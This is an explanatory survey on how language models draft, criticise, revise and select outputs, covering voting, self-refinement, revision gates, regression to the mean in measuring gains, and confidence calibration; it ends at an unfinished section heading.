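# Can language models predict which of their own drafts will improve most under revision?

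## How language models draft, criticise, revise and choose

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often don't produce their best work on the first attempt. Developers therefore ask a model for several drafts and keep one, have it criticise and rewrite a draft, or combine the two methods. A draft here means any complete first output that could go to the user as it stands, such as an answer, an essay or a program. A revision is a new output that the model produces from a draft. Researchers call these methods test-time scaling because they use extra computing power each time the model is used, after its training is over.

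Drafting and revising take time and money, so a system has to choose which drafts to revise. The best draft may not be the one that would improve most, since it may have no room to improve, while a useless draft may need only one line changed to be correct.

### Why one model gives different drafts

At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Once two drafts differ by one token, the model continues each one from different text. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. At low temperature, it nearly always picks the most likely one. Raising the temperature makes the drafts more varied but also adds mistakes.

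A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines reported sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The responses differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size varies with its load. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

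For anyone who wants several drafts, some randomness is welcome. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured success at many temperatures for four models, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each setting. Almost every question fell into one of two patterns. Either the model was right at zero and got worse as the temperature rose, or it was wrong at zero and its chance of success climbed to a single peak before falling. On questions of the second sort, a model without randomness just repeats its mistake. (Users cannot always adjust this. OpenRouter, a company that relays requests to many models, lists temperature as unsupported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.)

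If each draft is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent drafts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2 and ten drafts, this is about 89%, but a correct draft still has to be identified among the ten.

### One small task, five procedures

One example task in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is to write a Python function that returns the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Suppose a model writes four drafts.

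- Draft A adds the numbers in a loop. It is correct, but slow when n is large.
- Draft B has the same loop and stops one number early, so for n = 4 it returns 6 instead of 10.
- Draft C returns n(n + 1)/2, which is correct and immediate.
- Draft D adds n to the sum up to n − 1, which it computes by calling itself. It has no line that tells it when to stop, so it crashes.

In best-of-n, the model writes n drafts and a selector returns the one with the highest score. Here the selector could be a set of tests. A and C pass, B and D fail, and a speed test separates A from C. If no tests are supplied, the model can write them. *CoSPlay* (2026) scores each program by how many of these model-written tests it passes, and breaks ties by how well outputs agree on further random inputs. However, a model that miscounts in draft B may also write a test that expects the wrong answer, 6. According to *A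 Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the compute needed for best-of-n is roughly proportional to n, though the drafts can run in parallel, and more drafts help only if they differ enough and the selector is reliable.

Majority voting selects an answer without judging the quality of the drafts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models reason through each question 40 times and returned the most frequent final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems. The idea is that correct lines of reasoning agree on a final answer more often than mistaken ones do.

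Voting works only if a program can tell which answers match, but two correct programs rarely have the same text. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) instead ran every draft on the same inputs, discarded those that crashed and counted matching outputs. For n = 0, 4 and 10, drafts A and C both return 0, 10 and 55, while B returns 0, 6 and 45. A and C each get four matches and B gets two, because all three return 0 when n is 0. *Semantic Voting* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It groups programs that behave identically on every input and returns the shortest one from the largest group, which here would be C.

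Launer and colleagues tested a small Qwen model with 64 drafts per problem. A single draft was right 30.8% of the time on average, and the vote was right 41.2% of the time. At least one draft was right for 48.9% of problems, which is the score of an oracle, an imaginary selector that sees every outcome and always chooses correctly. The vote used the benchmark's own test inputs, which a user would not normally have. A vote fails when too many drafts share a mistake, as when three copies of draft B outvote A and C, and the Qwen model's wrong programs did often agree with one another.

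The Self-Refine loop works on a single draft. The model writes the draft, then is asked for feedback on it that names the fault and proposes a concrete change. It then writes a revision based on the task, its earlier attempts and the feedback. These steps repeat until the feedback contains a stop signal or the limit on rounds is reached (four in the original experiments), and the user gets the last version. For draft A, the feedback is that the draft's loop is slow and a formula would do, and the revision is draft C.

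Madaan and colleagues tried this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all since superseded. Revision raised the preference score of GPT-4's dialogue replies from 25.4% to 74.6%, and its code optimisation score from 27.3% to 36.0%. Its mathematics score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and the other two models gained just as little. The mathematics gains were small because the feedback was poor. ChatGPT's feedback on its own work was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems.

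A model can revise a draft using outside evidence instead of its own judgment of the draft. Running draft B shows that the function returned 6 for n = 4 where the test expected 10. Running draft D produces an error message that points to the missing stop. The model then revises with information it did not have when it wrote the draft. For factual questions, the evidence can be retrieved text. In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model answer from memory, then gave it the answer back with five Wikipedia passages. With one of their three retrieval methods, revision turned 9.3% of all drafts from wrong to right (a repair) and 3.1% from right to wrong (a harm). In one of the harms, the draft correctly named Anne Boleyn as the second wife of Henry VIII. The top passage confirmed this and also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the revision changed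 the answer to Anne of Cleves.

The fifth procedure revises the system that writes the function. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an agent as a model plus its prompts, memory, tools and control logic, all of which can change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of its versions. In each round, a fixed rule picks one version as the parent. The parent examines logs of its own test runs, then proposes and adds a new feature to create a descendant. The system tests the descendant on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, the system discards it. For example, if an agent submits draft B because it never runs its programs, its descendant might try each program on small numbers before submitting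 it.

The rule favours parents with high scores and few children, but gives every version some chance of being chosen. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends the design, uses much the same rule to choose parents. Niu and colleagues point out that the best current agent will not necessarily produce the strongest descendants.

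### Scoring one draft or comparing two

Besides tests and votes, a selector can be a trained scorer, another model acting as judge, or the model that wrote the drafts. The selector that needs the least computation is confidence, the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Software can approximate it by averaging the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Confidence may be of little help in choosing between answers. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by such a probability, accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote, because the model rated nearly all its answers as about equally likely.

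A judge can mark each draft separately or compare two drafts and name the better one. The choice of format matters because separate marks can produce ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 mark answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 distinct values. Suppose four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same mark, the choice is left to chance, and the expected quality is about 0.74.

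On 7,000 pairs of answers, marking the answers separately produced a tie 59.8% of the time, while comparing them directly did so 3.9% of the time. Landesberg also found that separate marking achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over a random pick, and direct comparison achieved 61.2%. These figures somewhat overstate how well both formats work, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Direct comparison also did not always keep its advantage in stricter trials with four candidates.

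Comparing drafts also takes more judgements than marking each one separately. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had judges compare every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n drafts. Ten drafts therefore need 45 comparisons but only ten separate marks. The literature review in *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes comparisons as more stable than absolute scores and closer to people's judgements, but they can depend on which draft comes first. They can also fail to produce a ranking, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

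Either way, the judge normally assesses the drafts as they stand. A good judge shown C and D picks C, which revision cannot improve.

### Deciding before the revision or after it

A system can revise first and then decide what to keep. Manning's *Inference-time scaling via self-refinement*, a textbook chapter, describes a draft, critique and revision loop that accepts a revision only if it scores higher than the previous version. This uses compute on every revision, including those it discards, and how well it guards against bad revisions depends on the scorer. In the chapter's trials on mathematics problems, the scorers sometimes favoured polished wrong answers, and for the base model the loop often did best without scoring.

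The alternative is a gate, a rule that determines whether a draft will be revised before any revision exists. A gate avoids generating the revisions it rules out, but it has to rely on a forecast. Confidence in the draft is not enough to predict whether revision will help, because a draft that is probably wrong may still be wrong afterwards, and one that is probably right may stay right. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained a gate that takes the question, the draft and the retrieved passages as input. Depending on the retrieval method, it sent between 36% and 60% of drafts to revision, and final accuracy was 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points higher than when every draft was revised. It still let through 38% to 46% of the harmful revisions.

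### Which drafts should get the revisions?

Given n drafts and a budget for k revisions, which drafts should a system revise, and can the model that wrote them tell? Ten drafts and two revisions already give 45 possible pairs. The natural target is gain, the quality of the revision minus the quality of its draft, which can be negative. However, the draft that gains most may not become the best program. If the example left out draft C and allowed one revision, draft B would gain most, because changing one number makes it correct, but it would still be a slow loop. Draft A would gain only speed, but would end as the best program.

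One round of feedback and revision takes two calls to the model, so writing ten drafts and revising each once takes 30 calls, compared with 14 if only two are revised. A self-improving agent needs more computation because every new version must be tested on a benchmark.

Errors can also build up over repeated revisions. In the Wikipedia experiment, revision made about 6% of the correct drafts wrong. If, as an illustration, that rate held over ten independent rounds, roughly half of the correct answers would become wrong at least once, though later rounds might correct some of them. Agents face a further risk from evaluation noise, the variation in score when the same version is tested again. A version that scores well by luck can become the basis for many others, which inherit its faults.

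Researchers have answered the question in four ways. Some think a model only needs to judge the current quality of its drafts well, and should revise the strongest ones. Others think it should predict the gain from revision itself, because the best draft is not necessarily the one that will improve most. A third group holds that the only way to learn how much a draft will improve is to revise it, so part of the budget should go to trial revisions. A fourth holds that a model should not pick one draft to revise at all, and that the budget is better used elsewhere, for instance on writing more drafts and voting among them.

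## Three ways to rank drafts and how gain is measured

A system can rank drafts by how good they are now, how much it expects revision to improve them, or how good it expects them to be after revision. The three rankings can each put a different draft first. In a new example, a model has written three drafts, and a perfectly reliable judge scores them out of 100.

| Draft | Score now | Average score after revision | Gain | Share of missing points recovered |
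|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 74 | 4 | 13% |
| B | 55 | 80 | 25 | 56% |
| C | 30 | 60 | 30 | 43% |

Draft A is the best now, C gains the most and B ends best.

### Which ranking suits which aim

If the three drafts are attempts at the same task and the user will see only one, the system should revise B. Revising C would not help, even though C gains the most, because it would end at 60 and the system can already return A at 70.

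Ranking by gain makes sense when every draft will be used. If A, B and C were answers to three different people's questions, revising C would raise the total score from 155 to 185, while revising B would raise it to only 180. Ranking by current quality is enough when no draft can be revised, or when revision adds about the same amount to every draft.

A system that can look at a revision before deciding whether to keep it benefits from unpredictable results, which average scores don't capture. Suppose C's revision is equally likely to score 20 or 100, which still averages 60. The system returns the revision if it scores 100 and falls back on A, which scores 70, if it scores 20, so the expected score is 85. That beats revising B if B's revision reliably scores 80. This works only if the selector can tell a revision that scores 100 from one that scores 20.

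Weak drafts also have more room to improve. With a maximum of 100, A cannot gain more than 30 points, while C could gain 70. Some stroke researchers use a rule of this kind, in which a patient's improvement depends on how far the first score is from the maximum. If revision recovered 40% of the missing points in every draft, A would gain 12, B 18 and C 28, for final scores of 82, 73 and 58. C gains the most, but A still has the highest score. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* shows algebraically that a straight line predicting improvement from the missing points can be rewritten as one predicting the final score from the first.

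So a finding that weak drafts gain most is not a reason to avoid revising the strongest. B can overtake A only if B's faults are easier to fix than A's, as they are in the table.

### When answers are either right or wrong

Many experiments use questions with one correct answer. Revision can then repair a wrong answer or leave it wrong, and it can harm a right answer or leave it right. Only repairs and harms change accuracy.

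The recovery rate is the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs, and the harm rate is the share of right drafts that it breaks. Among 1,000 drafts, the number of repairs is 1,000 × (1 − accuracy) × recovery rate, and the number of harms is 1,000 × accuracy × harm rate. Subtracting the harms from the repairs and dividing by 1,000 gives an identity that Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, applies to 29 models:

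change in accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × recovery rate − accuracy × harm rate

Suppose revision repairs 40% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones. For a model that starts at 50% accuracy, the change is 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.05, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. For a model that starts at 90%, it is 0.1 × 0.40 − 0.9 × 0.05, a loss of 0.5 points. The repair and break rates are the same in both cases, but the second model has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to break.

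Both rates are shares of a group of drafts and are easily confused with shares of all drafts. In the Wikipedia experiment by Kashani Motlagh and colleagues, 52.6% of the drafts were wrong to begin with, so repairing 9.3% of all drafts is a recovery rate of about 18%.

The net change in accuracy can also hide how much a system could gain by choosing which drafts to revise. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues compare two hypothetical procedures that each raise accuracy by 3 points. One repairs 3% of drafts and harms none, so the system should revise everything. The other repairs 13% and harms 10%, so a gate that recognised the harmful cases could add up to 10 more points.

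### The break-even rule

Similar reasoning applies to a draft that is partly right, such as an answer that should contain ten facts. Let m be the share of those facts that the system expects to be missing or wrong. Let f be the share of faults that revision fixes, and d the share of correct content that it damages. The expected change in quality is mf − (1 − m)d. This is zero or more when m(f + d) is at least d, so revision is worthwhile on average when:

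m ≥ d / (f + d)

With f at 40% and d at 5%, the threshold is 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11%. If the system expects two of the ten facts to be wrong, it can expect revision to fix 0.8 of a fact and damage 0.4. If it expects only one to be wrong, it can expect revision to fix 0.4 and damage 0.45, so it should leave the draft alone. For an answer that is either right or wrong, m is the probability that it is wrong, so the system should revise whenever its confidence in the answer is below about 89%, provided its confidence is accurate.

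In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) use this rule to decide which answers to financial questions to revise. A developer can estimate f and d by revising every draft in a trial set with known answers and counting what changes.

The rule weighs a harm and a missed repair equally and ignores the resources a revision uses. If a harm is twice as bad, 2d replaces d and the threshold in the example rises from 11% to 20%. If instead a revision uses resources worth one percentage point of quality, the threshold is (d + 0.01) / (f + d), or about 13%.

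A bigger limitation is that f and d are averages. If they were the same for every draft, a draft of quality q would have an expected quality of f + (1 − f − d)q after revision. In the example, this is 0.40 + 0.55q, which rises with q. The strongest draft would always be expected to end best and the weakest to gain most, so a separate forecast of gain would add nothing to an accurate estimate of current quality. Such a forecast is useful only if some drafts have faults that are easier to fix, or correct parts that are easier to damage, and the model can identify them.

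### Low scores that rise on their own

Gain is hard to measure because in practice nobody has a perfectly reliable judge. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) asked 100 finance professionals to rate AI-written business briefs on a scale from 1 to 10. For each of 50 queries, they saw the original that earlier experts had liked best and two revisions of it, without knowing which was which. A language model had made one revision from the experts' comments and the other from their votes alone. The average rating rose from 6.87 for the originals to about 7.3 for the revisions.

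The correlation between an original's rating and its gain was −0.90, close to the minimum of −1. The weakest originals gained up to 4 points, while those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. Ling and colleagues attribute the losses to unnecessary restructuring that made strong briefs less specific. That may be right, but the ceiling must also play a part, since a brief rated 10 cannot go higher, and chance alone can produce a pattern like this.

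The reason is regression to the mean. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for epidemiologists, explains that unusually high or low measurements tend to be followed by ones closer to the average. A draft with a very low score may be bad, but the judge may also have scored it too low by chance, which is unlikely to happen again.

Suppose that 100 drafts all deserve a score of 60, but a noisy judge gives each one either 50 or 70 at random. The judge then scores the same unchanged drafts again. The drafts that first got 50 now average about 60, so they seem to have gained 10 points, while those that first got 70 seem to have lost 10. The correlation between first score and apparent gain is about −0.71, though no draft has improved.

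Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level and the Modulatory Effects...*, ran a simulation of this kind, using 50 pairs of unrelated random numbers to represent people's performance before and after brain stimulation. The average did not change, but the correlation between the first number and the change was −0.67. When they split the simulated people into low and high performers, the low performers improved significantly and the high performers declined significantly.

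Real scores are rarely pure noise, but Lega and colleagues calculate that if noise makes up 40% of the variance in first scores and the true link is practically zero, a researcher should still expect a correlation of about −0.39. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) mentions medical trials that were misleading in the same way. Blood pressure drugs seemed to work best in patients with very high pressure, but the link disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

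AI judges can be noisy enough for this to matter. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes a judge that assessed the same 100 replies four times at temperature zero and found 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. Real gains can be much smaller than that variation. In *RefineBench* (2025), which asked models to revise their answers without telling them what was wrong, the scores of proprietary reasoning models changed by between −0.8% and +2.6% over five turns.

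### Separating gain from luck

The simplest control is to score some unrevised drafts again. Suppose the unlucky drafts in the example, which first got 50, average 65 after revision, while similar unrevised drafts average 60 when the judge scores them again. Then 10 points of the apparent 15-point gain are luck, and revision added only 5. Ling and colleagues used the same ratings of the originals both to sort them by quality and to calculate their gains. Each average came from about ten ratings, so it could easily have been half a point too high or too low. Some of the −0.90 is therefore probably regression to the mean, though it is hard to say how much without a second set of ratings.

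Another solution is to use separate measurements for sorting and for calculating gain. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) did this with logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It measured each parent's quality on one half of the test tasks and the change in its descendant's score on the other half, so a lucky result on one task could not affect both figures. Better parents did not produce larger improvements. Chiolero and colleagues warn that a separate first measurement is still noisy, which makes a real link look weaker than it is. Researchers can correct for this if they know how much of the variance is noise, but a wrong estimate of the noise gives a wrong correction.

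A similar problem arises with right-or-wrong answers, because a draft can be right or wrong by luck. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and its "revision" ignores the draft and starts again. It will repair 60% of its wrong drafts and break 40% of its right ones. Despite these substantial rates, the change in accuracy, by the identity above, is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0. An experiment should therefore also compare revisions with fresh drafts.

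One attempt per question is not enough to tell whether a model's success rate on that question has changed. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two versions of a small Llama model on 2,000 questions, asking each question ten times. Based on single answers at temperature zero, 329 questions seemed to have changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but for 83 of them the ten repeated answers showed no reliable change. Single answers also missed 179 of the 425 questions on which the model's success rate had shifted.

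Luck also inflates winners' scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) covers systems that repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keep the best version. When the system chose a winner using only 16 test items, the winner's lead over the average candidate on new items was between 1% and 51% of its lead on the original 16.

### How to score a forecast

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of drafts that a forecast puts in the right order. In the opening example, the true order of gains is C, B, A. A model that predicted B, C, A would get two of the three pairs right, or 67%. Rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree, on a scale from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. Kendall's, a common version, is the share of right pairs minus the share of wrong pairs, or 0.33 here.

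Both measures count every pair equally, but when a system can revise only a few drafts, the top of the ranking matters most. Suppose a model ranks ten drafts perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. It still gets 36 of the 45 pairs right, or 80%, but a system that can revise only one draft would revise the worst one. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) found a similar conflict among methods for choosing between image-and-text models. The method with the better ranking score picked the worse model in 26% or 43% of comparisons, depending on the ranking measure.

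For gates, researchers can plot accuracy against the revision rate. They sort the drafts by predicted gain and revise a growing share of them, starting from the top. The curve begins at the accuracy of the unrevised drafts and ends at the accuracy after revising everything. With 1,000 drafts at 50% accuracy, a 40% recovery rate and a 5% harm rate, revising everything would repair 200 drafts and harm 25. A perfect forecast would rank the 200 repairs first and the 25 harms last, so accuracy would reach 70% after revising a fifth of the drafts and stay there until the harms brought it down to 67.5%. Revising a random fifth would give only 53.5%. A larger area under the curve means a better forecast across all budgets.

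A gate needs to beat both never revising and always revising. In this example, a gate that reached 64% would improve on the original 50% but fall short of the 67.5% from always revising.

Gains can be compared on a common scale by the share of the oracle gap that the forecast closes. The gap is the difference between the oracle's result and a simple policy's. Always revising falls short of the oracle by the number of harms, and never revising falls short by the number of repairs. With one of their retrieval methods, Kashani Motlagh and colleagues got 53.7% accuracy from always revising, 54.9% from their gate and 56.7% from the oracle, so the gate closed about 41% of the gap.

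Such percentages are comparable only if they use the same kind of baseline. The baseline in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long engineering tasks, is a random choice among eight attempts. Choosing by the agents' own forecasts achieved 41% of the oracle's improvement over that baseline, and choosing by their development test scores achieved 50%. The agents were forecasting how good their finished attempts were, not how much revision would improve them.

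### A direct test

To find out whether a model can tell which of its drafts will gain most, researchers could do the following:

1. Have the model write eight drafts for each of several hundred tasks.
2. Before any revision exists, have it rank each set of eight by expected gain. Ask separately for rankings by quality now and by expected quality after revision.
3. Revise every draft five times, using the same procedure each time.
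4. Mix the revisions with the unrevised drafts, remove all labels and score everything. Score the unrevised drafts at least twice.
5. Compare the average gain of the model's first choice with that of a random draft, the strongest draft and the weakest draft.

Weak drafts have more room to improve, so a model could beat random choice just by picking its worst draft. That would show only that it can judge quality, so the comparison should include the weakest draft as a baseline. For the ranking by expected final quality, the baseline is the strongest draft.

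Drafts should be compared only with other drafts for the same task. Otherwise, a model could score well by recognising which tasks leave room for improvement, which would not help it choose among eight attempts at a single task.

The test revises each draft several times because a single revision can turn out well or badly by chance. If the scores of a draft's revisions typically vary by 10 points, the average of five varies by about 4.5. Chance can also inflate the oracle's score. If researchers pick the draft with the highest average gain and then report that same average as the oracle's score, the model looks worse than it is by comparison. They can avoid this by using some of the revisions to identify the best draft and the rest to measure its gain.

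Judges should not see earlier scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) showed AI judges a made-up score, supposedly from an earlier round, and concluded that such scores compromise the judges' independence.

The test takes a lot of compute: at two calls per revision, each task requires 88 calls before any ranking or scoring. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have carried out the whole design.

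*Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (Zhang, 2026) is probably the closest study. A small Qwen model wrote 16 research ideas on each of ten topics, and the system then revised only four per topic. It chose them at random, for a mix of promise and variety, or because they seemed weak but recoverable. To find recoverable ideas, the model quickly assessed each one. Ideas ranked higher if they had a low score, needed work or seemed new, and lower if they had a fatal flaw. The system also avoided choosing ideas that were too similar.

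Over ten runs, choosing ideas at random produced an average of 22.2 strong, distinct ideas per run. Choosing weak but recoverable ideas produced 22.4 and used more computation, while choosing for promise and variety produced 23.7. The same Qwen model had scored the ideas, so Zhang also gave 72 of them to four outside models without saying how the system had chosen them. These models rated revised ideas clearly higher than unrevised ones, at 6.87 versus 5.31 on a nine-point scale. But they rated the randomly chosen ideas 6.91 and those from each of the other two methods 6.77, a small difference based on only 12 ideas per method.

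Random choice was therefore hard to beat, at least for a model this small. But the model was not asked to predict gain, and the quick assessment combined weakness, novelty and fixability into one number. A model may be able to recognise a weak idea without being able to predict how much revision would improve it.

In work on self-improving agents, *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the design. It modifies several existing agents with the same procedure and compares their average improvement. The highest-scoring agent did not improve the most in any of the four groups. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) addresses measurement by separating evaluation noise from the differences between one run of self-improvement and the next.

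## The view that judging current quality is enough

The simplest way to choose drafts for revision is to estimate how good each one is now, without predicting how much it will improve. Supporters of this view accept that some drafts improve more than others. They argue that a good estimate of current quality is enough to make most decisions, so predicting improvement as well adds little.

The argument is strongest when answers are either right or wrong. Revision cannot harm a wrong answer or repair a right one, so a system that could identify the wrong drafts could revise only those. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, revising the 500 wrong ones would repair 200 and harm none. Accuracy would reach 70%, the same as with a perfect forecast of gain, but 300 of the revisions would fail.

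A system can use the same estimate of current quality to pick its weakest drafts for revision, when every answer will be used, or its strongest, when it will return only one. Developers can also test the estimate without producing any revisions, since they need only drafts and correct answers.

The case for judging only current quality is weaker when few drafts can be revised. Suppose the system can revise only 200 of the 1,000 drafts. If it can identify the wrong drafts but can't predict which ones revision will fix, it fixes about 80 of the 200 (40%) and reaches 58% accuracy, compared with 70% for a perfect forecast. Real systems also have to rely on the model's confidence to guess which drafts are wrong.

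### Three ways to measure confidence

The most direct method is to ask the model. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) contains the question and the model's earlier answer, with an instruction to choose one of ten levels, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

Another method uses token probabilities. Averaging them over the answer takes little compute, but the result also depends on how predictable the wording is. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) instead prompts the model to judge whether its proposed answer is correct and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. If "True" is three times as likely as "False", the confidence is 75%.

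The third method is to take a majority vote and use the winning answer's share as the confidence. If seven of ten answers match, the confidence is 70%. Both the vote and the confidence can mislead when many answers share a mistake.

None of the three methods is clearly best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared them on 50 hard science questions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the True/False method, but 50 questions are too few to show which is best. All three were weak on competition mathematics, where the model gave a readable confidence figure for only three of 50 problems. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the way researchers measure success can change which method looks better, even for the same answers.

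### How well confidence tracks correctness

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence are right. Calibration alone does not help anyone choose drafts. As *CALIBER* (2026) points out, a model could state its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. It would look well calibrated, but its scores would not show which answers were likely to be wrong.

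AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. At 0.7, a system given one right draft and one wrong draft, and revising the one with lower confidence, would revise the right one 30% of the time.

Picking a fixed number of drafts requires only a good ranking. The break-even rule also requires accurate percentages, because it compares confidence with a threshold, such as the 89% in the earlier example. Developers can often correct the percentages with a trial set, but this does not improve a poor ranking.

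Recent models can rank their chances of success fairly well even when the probabilities they state are badly wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then try to solve them. On the 87 suitable problems, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. Its forecasts ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, and five of the other 70. Nine successes allow only a rough estimate, but someone with limited computing power would still have done better by trying the problems with the highest forecasts first.

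Calibration also varies greatly between models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from 2025 and early 2026. They scored the models' stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse.

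The same stated confidence can correspond to different levels of accuracy in different models. In a chart-reading test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 84.3%.

Confidence estimates can become better calibrated without ranking predictions any better. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a model that predicts real events. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. A simple program that estimated confidence from the model's internal activity was much better calibrated, but it ranked predictions about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.756 compared with 0.758 for stated confidence.

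Stated confidence may also reflect a model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without extended reasoning, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated as a number. But stated confidence was usually better than token probabilities at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer. Kumaran found the same tendency in four reasoning models. A gate that relies on stated confidence may therefore skip revision of the drafts a model is inclined to keep, including wrong ones.

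### When confidence is provably enough

The best theoretical support for this view comes from work on cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and the system calls a more expensive one only when needed. Revision can be treated as a cascade, with the reviser as the second model.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best rule is to call the second model when:

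P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > c

Here, c is the cost of the call. For revision, the left side is the expected gain. The usual shortcut is to use only the first model's confidence and call the second model when that confidence is below a threshold.

Jitkrittum and colleagues also proved when the shortcut is just as good at every budget. The less likely the first model is to answer a question correctly, the more the second model must add. This is true if the second model is equally reliable on every question. For example, if it has a 90% chance of being right on each one, it adds 50 percentage points where the first model has a 40% chance and 20 where the first has a 70% chance.

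A reviser is unlikely to be equally reliable on every draft, since good drafts usually lead to better revisions, but the condition can still hold. If the recovery and harm rates are the same for every draft, the least certain drafts have the most to gain, as the break-even calculation showed. A system then needs only its confidence in each draft, provided that this confidence ranks the drafts by their true chance of being right.

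The shortcut fails when the second model's success depends on something that confidence does not capture. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed this with image classifiers in three settings:

- **The second model is a specialist.** They trained it on every dog photograph in a large collection but on few of the other images. The confidence rule kept sending it pictures of other things, which it often got wrong. When they trained it on the whole collection, taking its strengths into account made little difference.
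- **Some questions have no reliable answer.** They gave random labels to the images in some classes. Neither model could do better than chance on these, but low confidence still led the system to spend its budget on them.
- **The test differs from the training data.** Some classes were rare in training but common in the test. The larger model coped better with them, which the first model's confidence did not reveal.

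All three problems can arise with revision. A reviser may be good at fixing calculations but bad at noticing a misread question. The question itself may also be ambiguous or lack the information needed to answer it.

Jitkrittum and colleagues then trained a small network to predict where the second model would do better, using only the first model's output. It beat the confidence rule in these settings. But when the second model's mistakes are hard to predict, such a network can do no better than the confidence rule. In one test, it fitted its training images too closely and failed on new ones. These experiments used image classifiers that each classified the image from scratch, whereas a reviser reads the draft and may be misled by it.

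### CoRefine

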